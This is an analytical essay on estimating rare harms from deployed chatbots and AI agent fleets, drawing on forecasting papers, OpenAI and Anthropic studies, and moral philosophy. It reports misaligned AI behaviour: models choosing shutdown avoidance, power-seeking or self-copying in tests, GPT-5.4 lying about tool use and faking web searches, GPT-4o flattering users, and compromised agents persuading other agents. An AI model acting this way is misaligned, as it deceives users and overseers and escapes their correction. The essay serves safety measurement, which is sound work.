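For the same test, the rule of three bounds the failure rate at 3 in 1,000 after a thousand clean answers, which is about 2,000 times higher than the forecast. This bound is loose because the rule assumes nothing about the shape of the tail. The forecast is far more useful, but it assumes that the line stays straight. It is also sensitive to luck. If the highest probability in the test had been 1 in 3,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for the worst query in a million would be 21% instead of 6.5%. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

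### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had another model write 100,000 queries designed to get the answer. They tested the models on 100 to 1,000 of these queries and used the results to forecast what would happen with 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word in it.

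They also studied misaligned actions by asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts, which are the instructions a company uses to adapt a model to its product. In each question, one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere.

The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The log-normal method, included for comparison, fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

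| What they forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, dangerous substances | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that produce a misaligned choice | 1.0 | 4.1 |

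The straight line is clearly better than the bell curve, but its average error of 1.7 means its forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Larger tests gave better forecasts, and 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

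A forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. The straight line was too low in 34% of the forecasts about dangerous substances, and the bell curve was too low in 72%. When Jones and colleagues used the forecasts to choose between two models for finding attacks, the forecasts were slightly too high, and the overestimate grew as they extended the line further.

A smaller experiment came closer to what a developer wants to know. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether the key word appeared in each answer. The forecasts were off by a factor of only 1.5 on average. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later one did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time, which would give a developer a useful but incomplete warning.

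In all these experiments, the test queries came from the same source as the later ones, and the later set was at most about a thousand times larger. Forecasting from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million, a thousand times further than in these experiments.

### Kinds of query that the test never included

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people had with ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Their risk score was based on the probability that the model's reply begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the forecast of the highest score was too low for every one. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large miss, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the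 worst of 2,050 others.

Part of the forecast error is chance, since the highest scores in a small test vary a lot. The usual way of assigning ranks to those scores also makes the fitted line slightly too steep on average, so the forecasts tend to be too high, as Jones and colleagues found. The shape of the tail can cause errors in either direction. If high scores are more common than an exponential tail allows, the forecast will be too low.

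The most dangerous error comes from a rare kind of query that the test misses. Suppose that in the invented example one query in 50,000 is in a language that the model's safety training barely covered, and that half of those queries get a harmful answer. These queries add 10 harmful answers per million to the 1.3 already forecast. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 2% chance of including one, and if it includes none, the ten highest scores still lie close to the same line. By the rule of three, the developer would need to test about 150,000 queries to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

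Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model instead of the forecast. They train it so that a line fitted to the results of a small test predicts the worst results in a larger set. In a game where the model has to keep a password secret, this reduced the forecast's squared error about sixtyfold. A gentler version of the training reduced it about threefold on the toxic prompts. But when they removed a safeguard that stops training from raising risk scores, the forecasts became more accurate while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so this is more a promising idea than a tool that a large developer could use today.

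### Queries that change

The forecast also assumes that people will send the same mix of queries after release as in the test. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a harmful request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Results from a test set written in one style may therefore be weak evidence about users who write in another.

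Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, show that estimates of rare behaviour can depend heavily on the source of the prompts. To estimate a small probability, they work in stages. They set a threshold for bad behaviour that a modest share of prompts reaches, search for more prompts like the ones that reached it, set a higher threshold that a share of the new prompts reaches, and multiply the shares. Three stages of one in ten, for example, give one in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. But an algorithm generated the prompts from another language model's vocabulary, and changing that model changed the estimates substantially. Eshra and colleagues therefore say that their figures aren't estimates of how common the behaviour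 is in real use.

Users can also adapt to what they find. Jones and colleagues assume that attackers don't, and leave adaptation for later work. In the invented example, the worst query in a million succeeds 6.5% of the time. If its author posts it on a forum and 10,000 people copy it, they get about 650 harmful answers, against 1.3 per million in the forecast. A single user with no skill can also get a harmful answer by repeating a query. If the query has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, sending it 10,000 times gives a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer.

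The assumption is much more reasonable for accidental harms, where users aren't looking for the failure. For example, a forecast of how often a chatbot will invent a medical dose has to account for new topics and new kinds of user, but not for users sharing ways to trigger the failure.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has tested forecasts against real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations that people had with the previous ChatGPT model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model writes the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rate of each kind is the forecast. After release, the same grader measures the rates in real conversations. The study covers about 1.3 million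 conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
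| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast that lying about tools would triple is impressive. Calculator hacking was forecast to become less common, but it became three times as common, and the observed rate was 21 times the forecast. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate.

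For types of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times out of 13. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, did so 7 times. This comparison makes the forecasts look somewhat better than they are, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much.

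Williams and colleagues registered in advance the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat the simple rule of assuming that the new model misbehaves exactly as often as the old one. The results didn't support it. The forecasts were better for 11 of the 20 categories, but not on the average score the team had chosen. OpenAI froze these forecasts on 20 April 2026, after GPT-5.4 came out but a day before anyone on the team saw the outcomes. An earlier set, frozen on 6 March before the release and before OpenAI improved the method, didn't beat the simple rule either.

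Williams and colleagues then replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, to separate the effect of using old conversations from the effect of an artificial setting. Most of the largest errors came from the setting, such as tools that behaved differently from the real ones. With a perfect copy of the real setting, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So conversations with the previous model were a good substitute for conversations with the new one, at least between releases a few months apart. The researchers warn that this may not hold when a model gains substantially new abilities.

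Replaying real conversations also reduces the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests and 5.1% of replayed ones, compared with 99% to 100% of sessions from conventional tests.

Outsiders can't use private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with 100,000 public conversations from WildChat (*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, 2026). The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, which is surprisingly good for conversations that were two to three years old. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with tools and long tasks than for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and 3% of the sampled conversations contained only a greeting.

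### The rates that replay can't reach

A sample of real conversations can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million. The chance that it does is about 10%.

Noticing a new kind of misbehaviour takes more than one example. The audit relies on the assumption that it will find any new kind that appears at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. To be 95% confident that up to ten new kinds would each appear that often, the expected number of appearances of each has to be about 20, instead of the 3 in the rule of three. The audit can therefore rule out only new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in at least about 1 reply in 35,000. At a billion replies a day, misbehaviour just below that rate would occur almost 29,000 times a day.

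The sample also leaves out companies' use of the model through OpenAI's API, conversations with attached files, and ChatGPT's Temporary Chats. People planning something harmful have a reason to prefer Temporary Chats, so misuse could be more common in the conversations OpenAI left out.

Extrapolating from a fitted line and replaying conversations have complementary weaknesses, and a developer could combine the two methods by measuring elicitation probabilities on real conversations. Finding the ten highest probabilities among a million queries would take a lot of computation, but the developer could stop sampling early for queries that are clearly not in the top ten, as Jones and colleagues suggest. None of these papers compares such a forecast with how a released model then behaved.

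A gradual release would make the comparison possible. If the first 10 million conversations come from a limited group of users, a forecast for the first billion extends the line only a hundredfold, within the range that Jones and colleagues tested. They also propose tracking the highest elicitation probability while the model is in use. If it rises well above the line, users have probably sent a kind of query that the test didn't include, or started to share one that works. The developer should then revise the forecast before giving more people access.

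## Consumer chatbots: small harms across a billion users

Forecasts made before release predict how often a chatbot will break a rule, but a chatbot can also do harm without breaking any. If someone asks it every evening whether their partner really loves them, each answer may be polite and within the rules, yet after a year the person may trust their own judgement less. Consumer chatbots now have close to a billion weekly users, so small or rare harms can still add up to a large total.

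### How many people are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users who show signs of serious trouble in a given week. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts the shares into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
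|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs | 1.2 million |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The total is between 1.2 million and 3 million people.

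The number of users has since grown to more than 900 million a week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still applied the October 2025 share to that number, which gives 1.35 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning or intent. The increase of 150,000 people reflects only the growth in users, because the calculation assumes the share stayed the same.

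A weekly share also doesn't tell you how many people are affected in a year. If the same 1.2 million people show signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly total is 1.2 million, which would mean a small group in lasting danger. If they are different people each week, more than 60 million people a year would each have a short crisis.

### Distress and harm

The estimates count people in distress and don't show that ChatGPT harmed any of them. People had such crises long before chatbots, and some may talk to ChatGPT because they are already in crisis.

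NPR describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at 29. For months she had confided in a ChatGPT therapist named Harry, while her parents, her best friend and her human therapist didn't know how ill she was. Her mother has nearly 1,800 pages of these conversations, but nobody can learn from them whether Sophie would have told a person without the chatbot.

To measure harm, researchers would have to compare similar people with and without the chatbot, preferably assigned at random. If using a chatbot raised the share of people with suicidal plans in a given week from 0.15% to 0.165%, that would mean 120,000 more people a week among 800 million users. But a trial would need about 1.1 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to rely on surveys or medical records, because the people without a chatbot have no chats to analyse.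 And researchers who learned that a participant was planning suicide would be ethically bound to step in, which would change the result.

Trials are more practical for common outcomes, such as loneliness. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites two randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI, and neither found a discernible long-term benefit to psychological wellbeing.

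A developer can more easily compare two versions of its own model. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update reduced the rate of replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. Nobody outside the company can convert these percentages into numbers of people without knowing the rate before the update. In test conversations about suicide and self-harm that OpenAI chose to be difficult, the share of acceptable replies rose from 77% to 91%. Because the conversations were difficult, the remaining 9% is a poor guide to the failure rate in ordinary use. Whether a reply is bad is also uncertain, since the clinicians who rated replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

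### When errors outnumber real cases

No company can have people read a billion conversations, so automatic classifiers do most of the counting. As with the monitor for customer-data leaks, their false flags can easily outnumber the real cases if the thing they count is rare. Suppose that 0.01% of conversations contain the problem, and that a classifier catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of all other conversations. In a million conversations,

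- 100 contain the problem, and the classifier flags 90 of these;
- 999,900 don't, and the classifier flags about 1,000 of these.

The company counts 1,090 flags and estimates a rate of 0.109%, about eleven times the true rate. Only 8% of the flags are real. A classifier that caught every real case would not make the estimate more accurate, because nearly all of the error comes from false flags.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest deals with this when it estimates how often its users see forbidden content. Let θ be the true rate, r the share of real cases that the classifier catches, and f the share of other cases that it wrongly flags. Then

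measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f).

In the example, this correction recovers the true rate of 0.01%, but only if the company knows f very precisely. Suppose experts check 10,000 ordinary conversations and find that the classifier wrongly flagged ten of them. The true f could then plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%, and the corrected rate from zero to 0.07%. To know f to within 0.005 percentage points, which is half the true rate, experts would have to check about 1.5 million conversations.

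Checking the flags themselves takes far less work. If experts read 500 randomly chosen flagged conversations and find that 41 are real, then about 8% of the 0.109% is real, so the rate of real, flagged cases is about 0.009%, and probably between 0.006% and 0.012%. But this method can't find the cases the classifier missed, and the experts would have read 459 private conversations flagged by mistake.

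Human checking can change an estimate a lot, even for something fairly common. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a language model flagged signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of British police incident logs. Correcting for the errors that human reviewers found lowered the estimate to 5.0%.

A classifier can also miss most of the real cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an automatic judge that recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of failure in AI agents that handle transactions. If such a judge reports no failures, the correction formula can't help, and only human checks can show how many there were.

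OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, but its announcement doesn't include an error rate. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 for psychosis or mania, 0.05 of the 0.07 percentage points would be errors. The estimate would then fall from 560,000 people to about 160,000, plus any the system missed.

The share of users flagged also depends on how many messages each person sends. If a typical user sent 100 messages a week and the system wrongly flagged one message in 100,000, it would wrongly flag about 0.1% of users every week, which is more than the estimate for psychosis and mania. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people use ChatGPT more often over time, so the share of flagged users could rise even if nobody's mental health changed.

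### Finding patterns without reading the chats

Anthropic has a system for studying people's conversations with Claude without having its staff read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model notes a few facts about each conversation, such as its topic and language.
2. A clustering program groups conversations whose topics are similar.
3. A language model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a summary.
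4. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy, such as "writing assistance" with more specific kinds of writing below it, and staff browse this map.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on about 19,500 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% of them in the right category. Running it on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The model has to leave out private details when it describes a conversation, and again when it summarises a group of conversations. The system drops any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations. Finally, a model reads all the summaries and removes any that still contain private information, including anything that could identify a small village or business.

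These layers don't provide a formal guarantee like differential privacy, which is difficult to apply to free text. Tamkin and colleagues tested the layers instead and found no private information in the final summaries of 5,000 conversations. That is encouraging, but by the rule of three, ruling out a leak in one summary in a thousand takes about 3,000 summaries without a leak, and 5,000 conversations produce far fewer. Tamkin and colleagues also note that the layers may fail together, which is plausible because three of them use language models.

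Clio can find abuse that is invisible in single conversations. It once grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts turned out to belong to a coordinated network, and Anthropic banned them. For investigations like this one, Anthropic relaxes Clio's privacy protections by switching off the minimum group size and the final check of the summaries, and by letting a small number of staff trace the results back to accounts.

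Tamkin and colleagues say Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. It is better for finding harms that follow a common pattern.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues used Clio's methods to study a harm that few content rules cover. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In one group of conversations, users asked Claude what to write to somebody they were dating. Over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, Claude wrote them complete messages, with emojis and instructions such as how many hours to wait before sending. Many users sent the messages nearly unchanged, so they were hardly speaking for themselves, though a reviewer might approve each message on its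 own.

A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They randomly sampled about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, leaving about 110,000. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually occurred, such as a user regretting a message they had sent.

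| Finding | Share of conversations | Number per 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |
| User in a severely vulnerable state | about 0.3% | 300,000 |

Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer than severe potential to distort beliefs, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations.

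The rates vary widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all conversations. A company could therefore lower its overall rate by attracting more programmers, even if the rate for conversations about relationships stayed the same.

The first model also made the counting more reliable. Severe potential to distort beliefs occurred in only 0.076% of all conversations, but in about 1% of the 110,000 that the second model read. False flags are less of a problem at the higher rate, though they could still matter. If Opus wrongly rated 0.5% of the 110,000 as severe, about half of its severe ratings would be false.

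The validation is too small to rule this out. One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. In another test, the first model wrongly removed about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues say their results give a broad picture, not precise estimates. They also think the two rates of actual disempowerment are probably too low, because people who regret something often don't go back and tell the chatbot.

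Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary conversations for long, so the researchers instead looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

People choose whether to rate a conversation, so the trend may partly reflect a change in which conversations get rated. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 400 contain coding errors and 20 are disempowering. If a better model fixes half of the coding errors and people stop rating the fixed conversations, the share of disempowering ones rises from 2% to 2.5%, though there are still 20 of them. Users may also have become more willing to talk about personal problems. A shift towards riskier subjects can't be the whole explanation, because the rates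 also rose within the riskiest subjects. The increase began around the release of the Claude 4 models, but it was gradual, so Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to those models alone.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. They also did so when they seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, which suggests that they hadn't noticed the distortion. Their ratings were lower than average only when they appeared to have acted against their values, often with regret.

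### The update OpenAI withdrew

A developer that optimises its chatbot for such ratings may make it worse for its users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, that made it far too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

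The update had done well on OpenAI's automatic tests, and a small group of users who tried it early liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reactions and released the update. None of its required pre-release tests measured sycophancy, which testers have to check by comparing a model's answers to people with opposite opinions. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first explanation, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

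The trial with users could probably have caught the problem if OpenAI had measured it. Suppose an update doubles the rate of conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs, from 0.076% to 0.152%. With an accurate classifier, about 31,000 conversations with each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. A company with 500 million weekly users can collect that many quickly. But OpenAI's trial tracked ratings, preferences and usage, and if its users are like those in Anthropic's study, a more disempowering model would have scored higher.

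The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and better use of ChatGPT's memory of each user. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic, partly by weakening the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Testing changes one at a time can therefore miss their combined effects, just as testing episodes one at a time can. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems, even if other measurements look good.

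### Who bears the harm

Anyone who sets a limit on these harms has to decide how to add them up. Let h(u, t) be the harm that user u suffers in conversation t. Four limits are possible:

- **Total:** the sum of h(u, t) over all users and conversations is at most B.
- **Rate:** that sum divided by the number of conversations is at most r.
- **Worst-off user:** no h(u, t) is greater than m.
- **Harm per user over time:** for every user u, the sum of h(u, t) over a stated period is at most b.

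Suppose three chatbots keep people awake. Each has a million users who have one conversation a night, and each costs its users a total of a million minutes of sleep a night. The first costs every user one minute. The second costs 10,000 users 100 minutes each and the others nothing, with a different 10,000 every night until everyone has had a turn. The third costs the same 10,000 users 100 minutes every night. After 100 nights, the results are:

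| | Total | Average per conversation | Worst single night for anyone | Most that one person has lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, a little | 100 million minutes | 1 minute | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| A different 10,000 each night | 100 million minutes | 1 minute | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
| The same 10,000 every night | 100 million minutes | 1 minute | 100 minutes | 10,000 minutes, or 167 hours |

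Limits on the total and the rate can't tell the three cases apart. A limit on the worst single night can't tell the second from the third, although the third seriously harms 10,000 people. A limit on each person's sum over time identifies the third but can't tell the first two apart.

Published averages can hide this kind of difference. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, less than 2% of teenage users use ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break. If 2% did so every day, those sessions would account for about a quarter of a 15-minute daily average, and parents would want to know about those users much more than about the average.

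The limit per user over time fits most of these harms best, because dependence and false beliefs build up within one person. But it requires a company to link each person's conversations, which many users wouldn't want. Sharma and colleagues studied each conversation separately, so someone who asked Claude the same anxious question in 40 conversations would count as 40 mild cases. A company could compute each person's total automatically and publish only the distribution, for example how many users in 100,000 exceed the limit.

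An absolute limit for every user may be impossible to meet, since with a billion users somebody will always be in a terrible state for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. It could also tempt a company to turn away vulnerable people, some of whom may have nobody else to talk to. Limiting the number of people above some level is more realistic. Total harm also needs its own limit, because otherwise it could keep growing as a company adds users, even if the harm to each person stayed low.

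### Parfit's torturers

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit challenged the kind of reasoning a company might use to dismiss one lost minute, or one slightly flattering answer, as too small to count as harm. He imagined a thousand torturers with a thousand victims who are already in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on one victim's instrument. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but after a thousand turns the pain is severe.

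Then the torturers switch to a method in which each presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand instruments. By the end of the day the victims suffer just as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. If imperceptible harms don't count, none of the torturers has done anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act harms nobody by itself.

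A company that runs a chatbot has a weaker excuse than these torturers, because it causes all of the small harms itself. Giving one person a thousand slightly flattering answers is like turning the switch on one instrument a thousand times. The torturers' new method is closer to a market where a person uses several chatbots and each company contributes only a little of the harm.

Shelly Kagan replied in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that Parfit's case is impossible as described. The victim would call the pain mild at the start and severe at the end, so at least one turn must change what the victim would say. Nobody knows which one, so every turn carries a small chance of making a noticeable difference. If Kagan is right, adding up expected harms covers the case without a special principle about sets of acts. Others object that pain may be too vague to have such a turning point. On either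 view, it is a mistake to score the harm from each answer as zero.

Neither argument shows that small harms to *different* people add up to something as bad as a large harm to one person. T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that they don't. In his example, a technician at a television station is trapped and getting painful electric shocks, and the only way to free him at once is to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks we should free him however many millions are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

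These views can lead to different decisions about a chatbot. OpenAI shows teenagers reminders to take a break, and says that in nearly half of the conversations where one appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Some would have stopped anyway, so this doesn't show how well the reminders work. Suppose a stricter reminder would prevent the whole loss for the 10,000 people who each lose 100 minutes of sleep every night, but would take two minutes a night from each of the million users. The total loss would rise from one million minutes a night to two million. A limit on the total would be a reason to reject the reminder. Scanlon's argument would be a reason to adopt it, because losing two minutes a night doesn't compare with losing 100 minutes of sleep.

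## Agents that share one model: failures that happen together

Adding up the expected harm of each of a billion conversations gives the right expected total even if the harms are correlated, but the harm in the worst years depends on whether many episodes fail together. Suppose a company runs 10,000 episodes a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more in a year is about 1 in 9 million. If the episodes either all fail or all succeed, the chance is 1 in 10,000.

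A *common cause* is a shared fault or influence that makes many episodes fail together. It can cause most of the years with many failures even if it accounts for little of each episode's risk. Suppose a common cause accounts for a tenth of each episode's chance of failure, and the rest is independent. The chance of ten or more failures in a year is then about 1 in 100,000, 90 times higher than if all failures were independent. In nearly all of the years with ten or more failures, every episode fails.

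Thousands of copies of an AI agent may run on the same model with the same instructions and tools, so a faulty update will probably affect all of them, and a trick that works on one will probably work on the others.

### Measuring the bad years

*Expected shortfall* is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. For a random loss Y and a level τ, such as 0.95, it is

ES<sub>τ</sub>(Y) = 1/(1 − τ) × ∫<sub>τ</sub><sup>1</sup> VaR<sub>u</sub>(Y) du.

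VaR<sub>u</sub>(Y), the *value at risk*, is the level that the loss stays at or below with probability u. The integral averages these levels over the worst 1 − τ of cases. For the 10,000 episodes, the measures compare as follows:

| Failures in a year | Independent | All together |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 1 |
| Value at risk at 95% | 3 | 0 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% of years | 3.5 | 20 |
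| Expected shortfall, worst 0.01% of years | 7 | 10,000 |

A regulator who limited value at risk would rank the fleet that fails all at once as safer, because it has no failures in 95% of years. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of years, ranks the two fleets correctly. But most of those years are harmless here, so the average would still understate the size of the disaster.

### A shock that more agents don't dilute

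Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply expected shortfall to fleets of AI agents. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system, though the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. In their simplest model, the harm that agent k does in an episode is

L<sub>k</sub> = a<sub>k</sub>J + ξ<sub>k</sub>.

J is a common shock, such as a bad model update, which equals M with probability p and zero otherwise. The number a<sub>k</sub> measures how strongly the shock affects agent k, and averages 1 over the fleet. The last term is the agent's own random harm, which is independent of the other agents' and has a mean of μ. Nagaraj and Lee prove that, as the fleet grows, the expected shortfall of the average harm per agent approaches

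Mp/(1 − τ) + μ,

provided that p is at most 1 − τ.

In a large fleet, the agents' own harms average out to μ, and only the shock still varies. Suppose M is 1, μ is 0.15 and the shock happens 3% of the time, so the average harm is 0.18 per agent. The shock then happens in three fifths of the worst 5% of cases, which adds 0.6 to μ and makes the expected shortfall 0.75 per agent. Adding agents would bring the expected shortfall down to 0.15 per agent if there were no shock, but with the shock it can't go below 0.75. The total for the fleet is therefore about 750 units for 1,000 agents and 7,500 for 10,000.

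The natural remedy is to use several models. If half of the agents ran on a second model with an independent 3% shock, the expected shortfall would fall from 0.75 to about 0.66. With ten such models, it would be about 0.32.

These gains depend on the models failing independently, but the evidence suggests they don't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, which suggests the problem could grow as models improve.

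Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people independently, that share would have been 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or 0.3%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasts. On 568 questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, which could distort the figures.

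Agreement doesn't prove that the models share a fault. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models will agree a lot if both simply get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. This is a fair objection to calling 60% too high. But a situation that is too hard for every model can still make a company's thousands of agents fail together, even if the company buys from a second supplier.

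### Spread from agent to agent

One agent's failure can also cause another's. Nagaraj and Lee link agents at random, for example through shared passwords or files. Each agent has c links on average, and a compromised agent passes the problem along each link with probability q. The *branching ratio* β = cq is roughly the number of other agents that each compromised agent affects.

If β is below 1, the outbreak dies out. At 0.8, it reaches five agents on average, whether the fleet has ten thousand or a million. If β is above 1, the outbreak may reach a large fraction S of the fleet, where

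S = 1 − e<sup>−βS</sup>.

S is 31% when β is 1.2 and 80% when β is 2. S is also the chance that an outbreak starting from one random agent grows this large.

Agents can also spread a problem by persuasion. A compromised agent might send another agent a request that looks authorised, and the second agent would carry it out with its own permissions. If each agent can message c′ others and each message succeeds with probability r, the branching ratio becomes cq + c′r. Suppose the technical links contribute 0.8 and the messages 0.4. The ratio is then 1.2, so an outbreak can grow, but a security team that checked only the passwords and files would calculate 0.8 and conclude that outbreaks die out.

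The two terms add only if a persuaded agent can spread the problem through both routes. If it can only pass on the message, the larger term alone counts, and this fleet stays below the threshold. Nagaraj and Lee recommend using the sum because it gives an earlier warning.

### Agents that respond to one another

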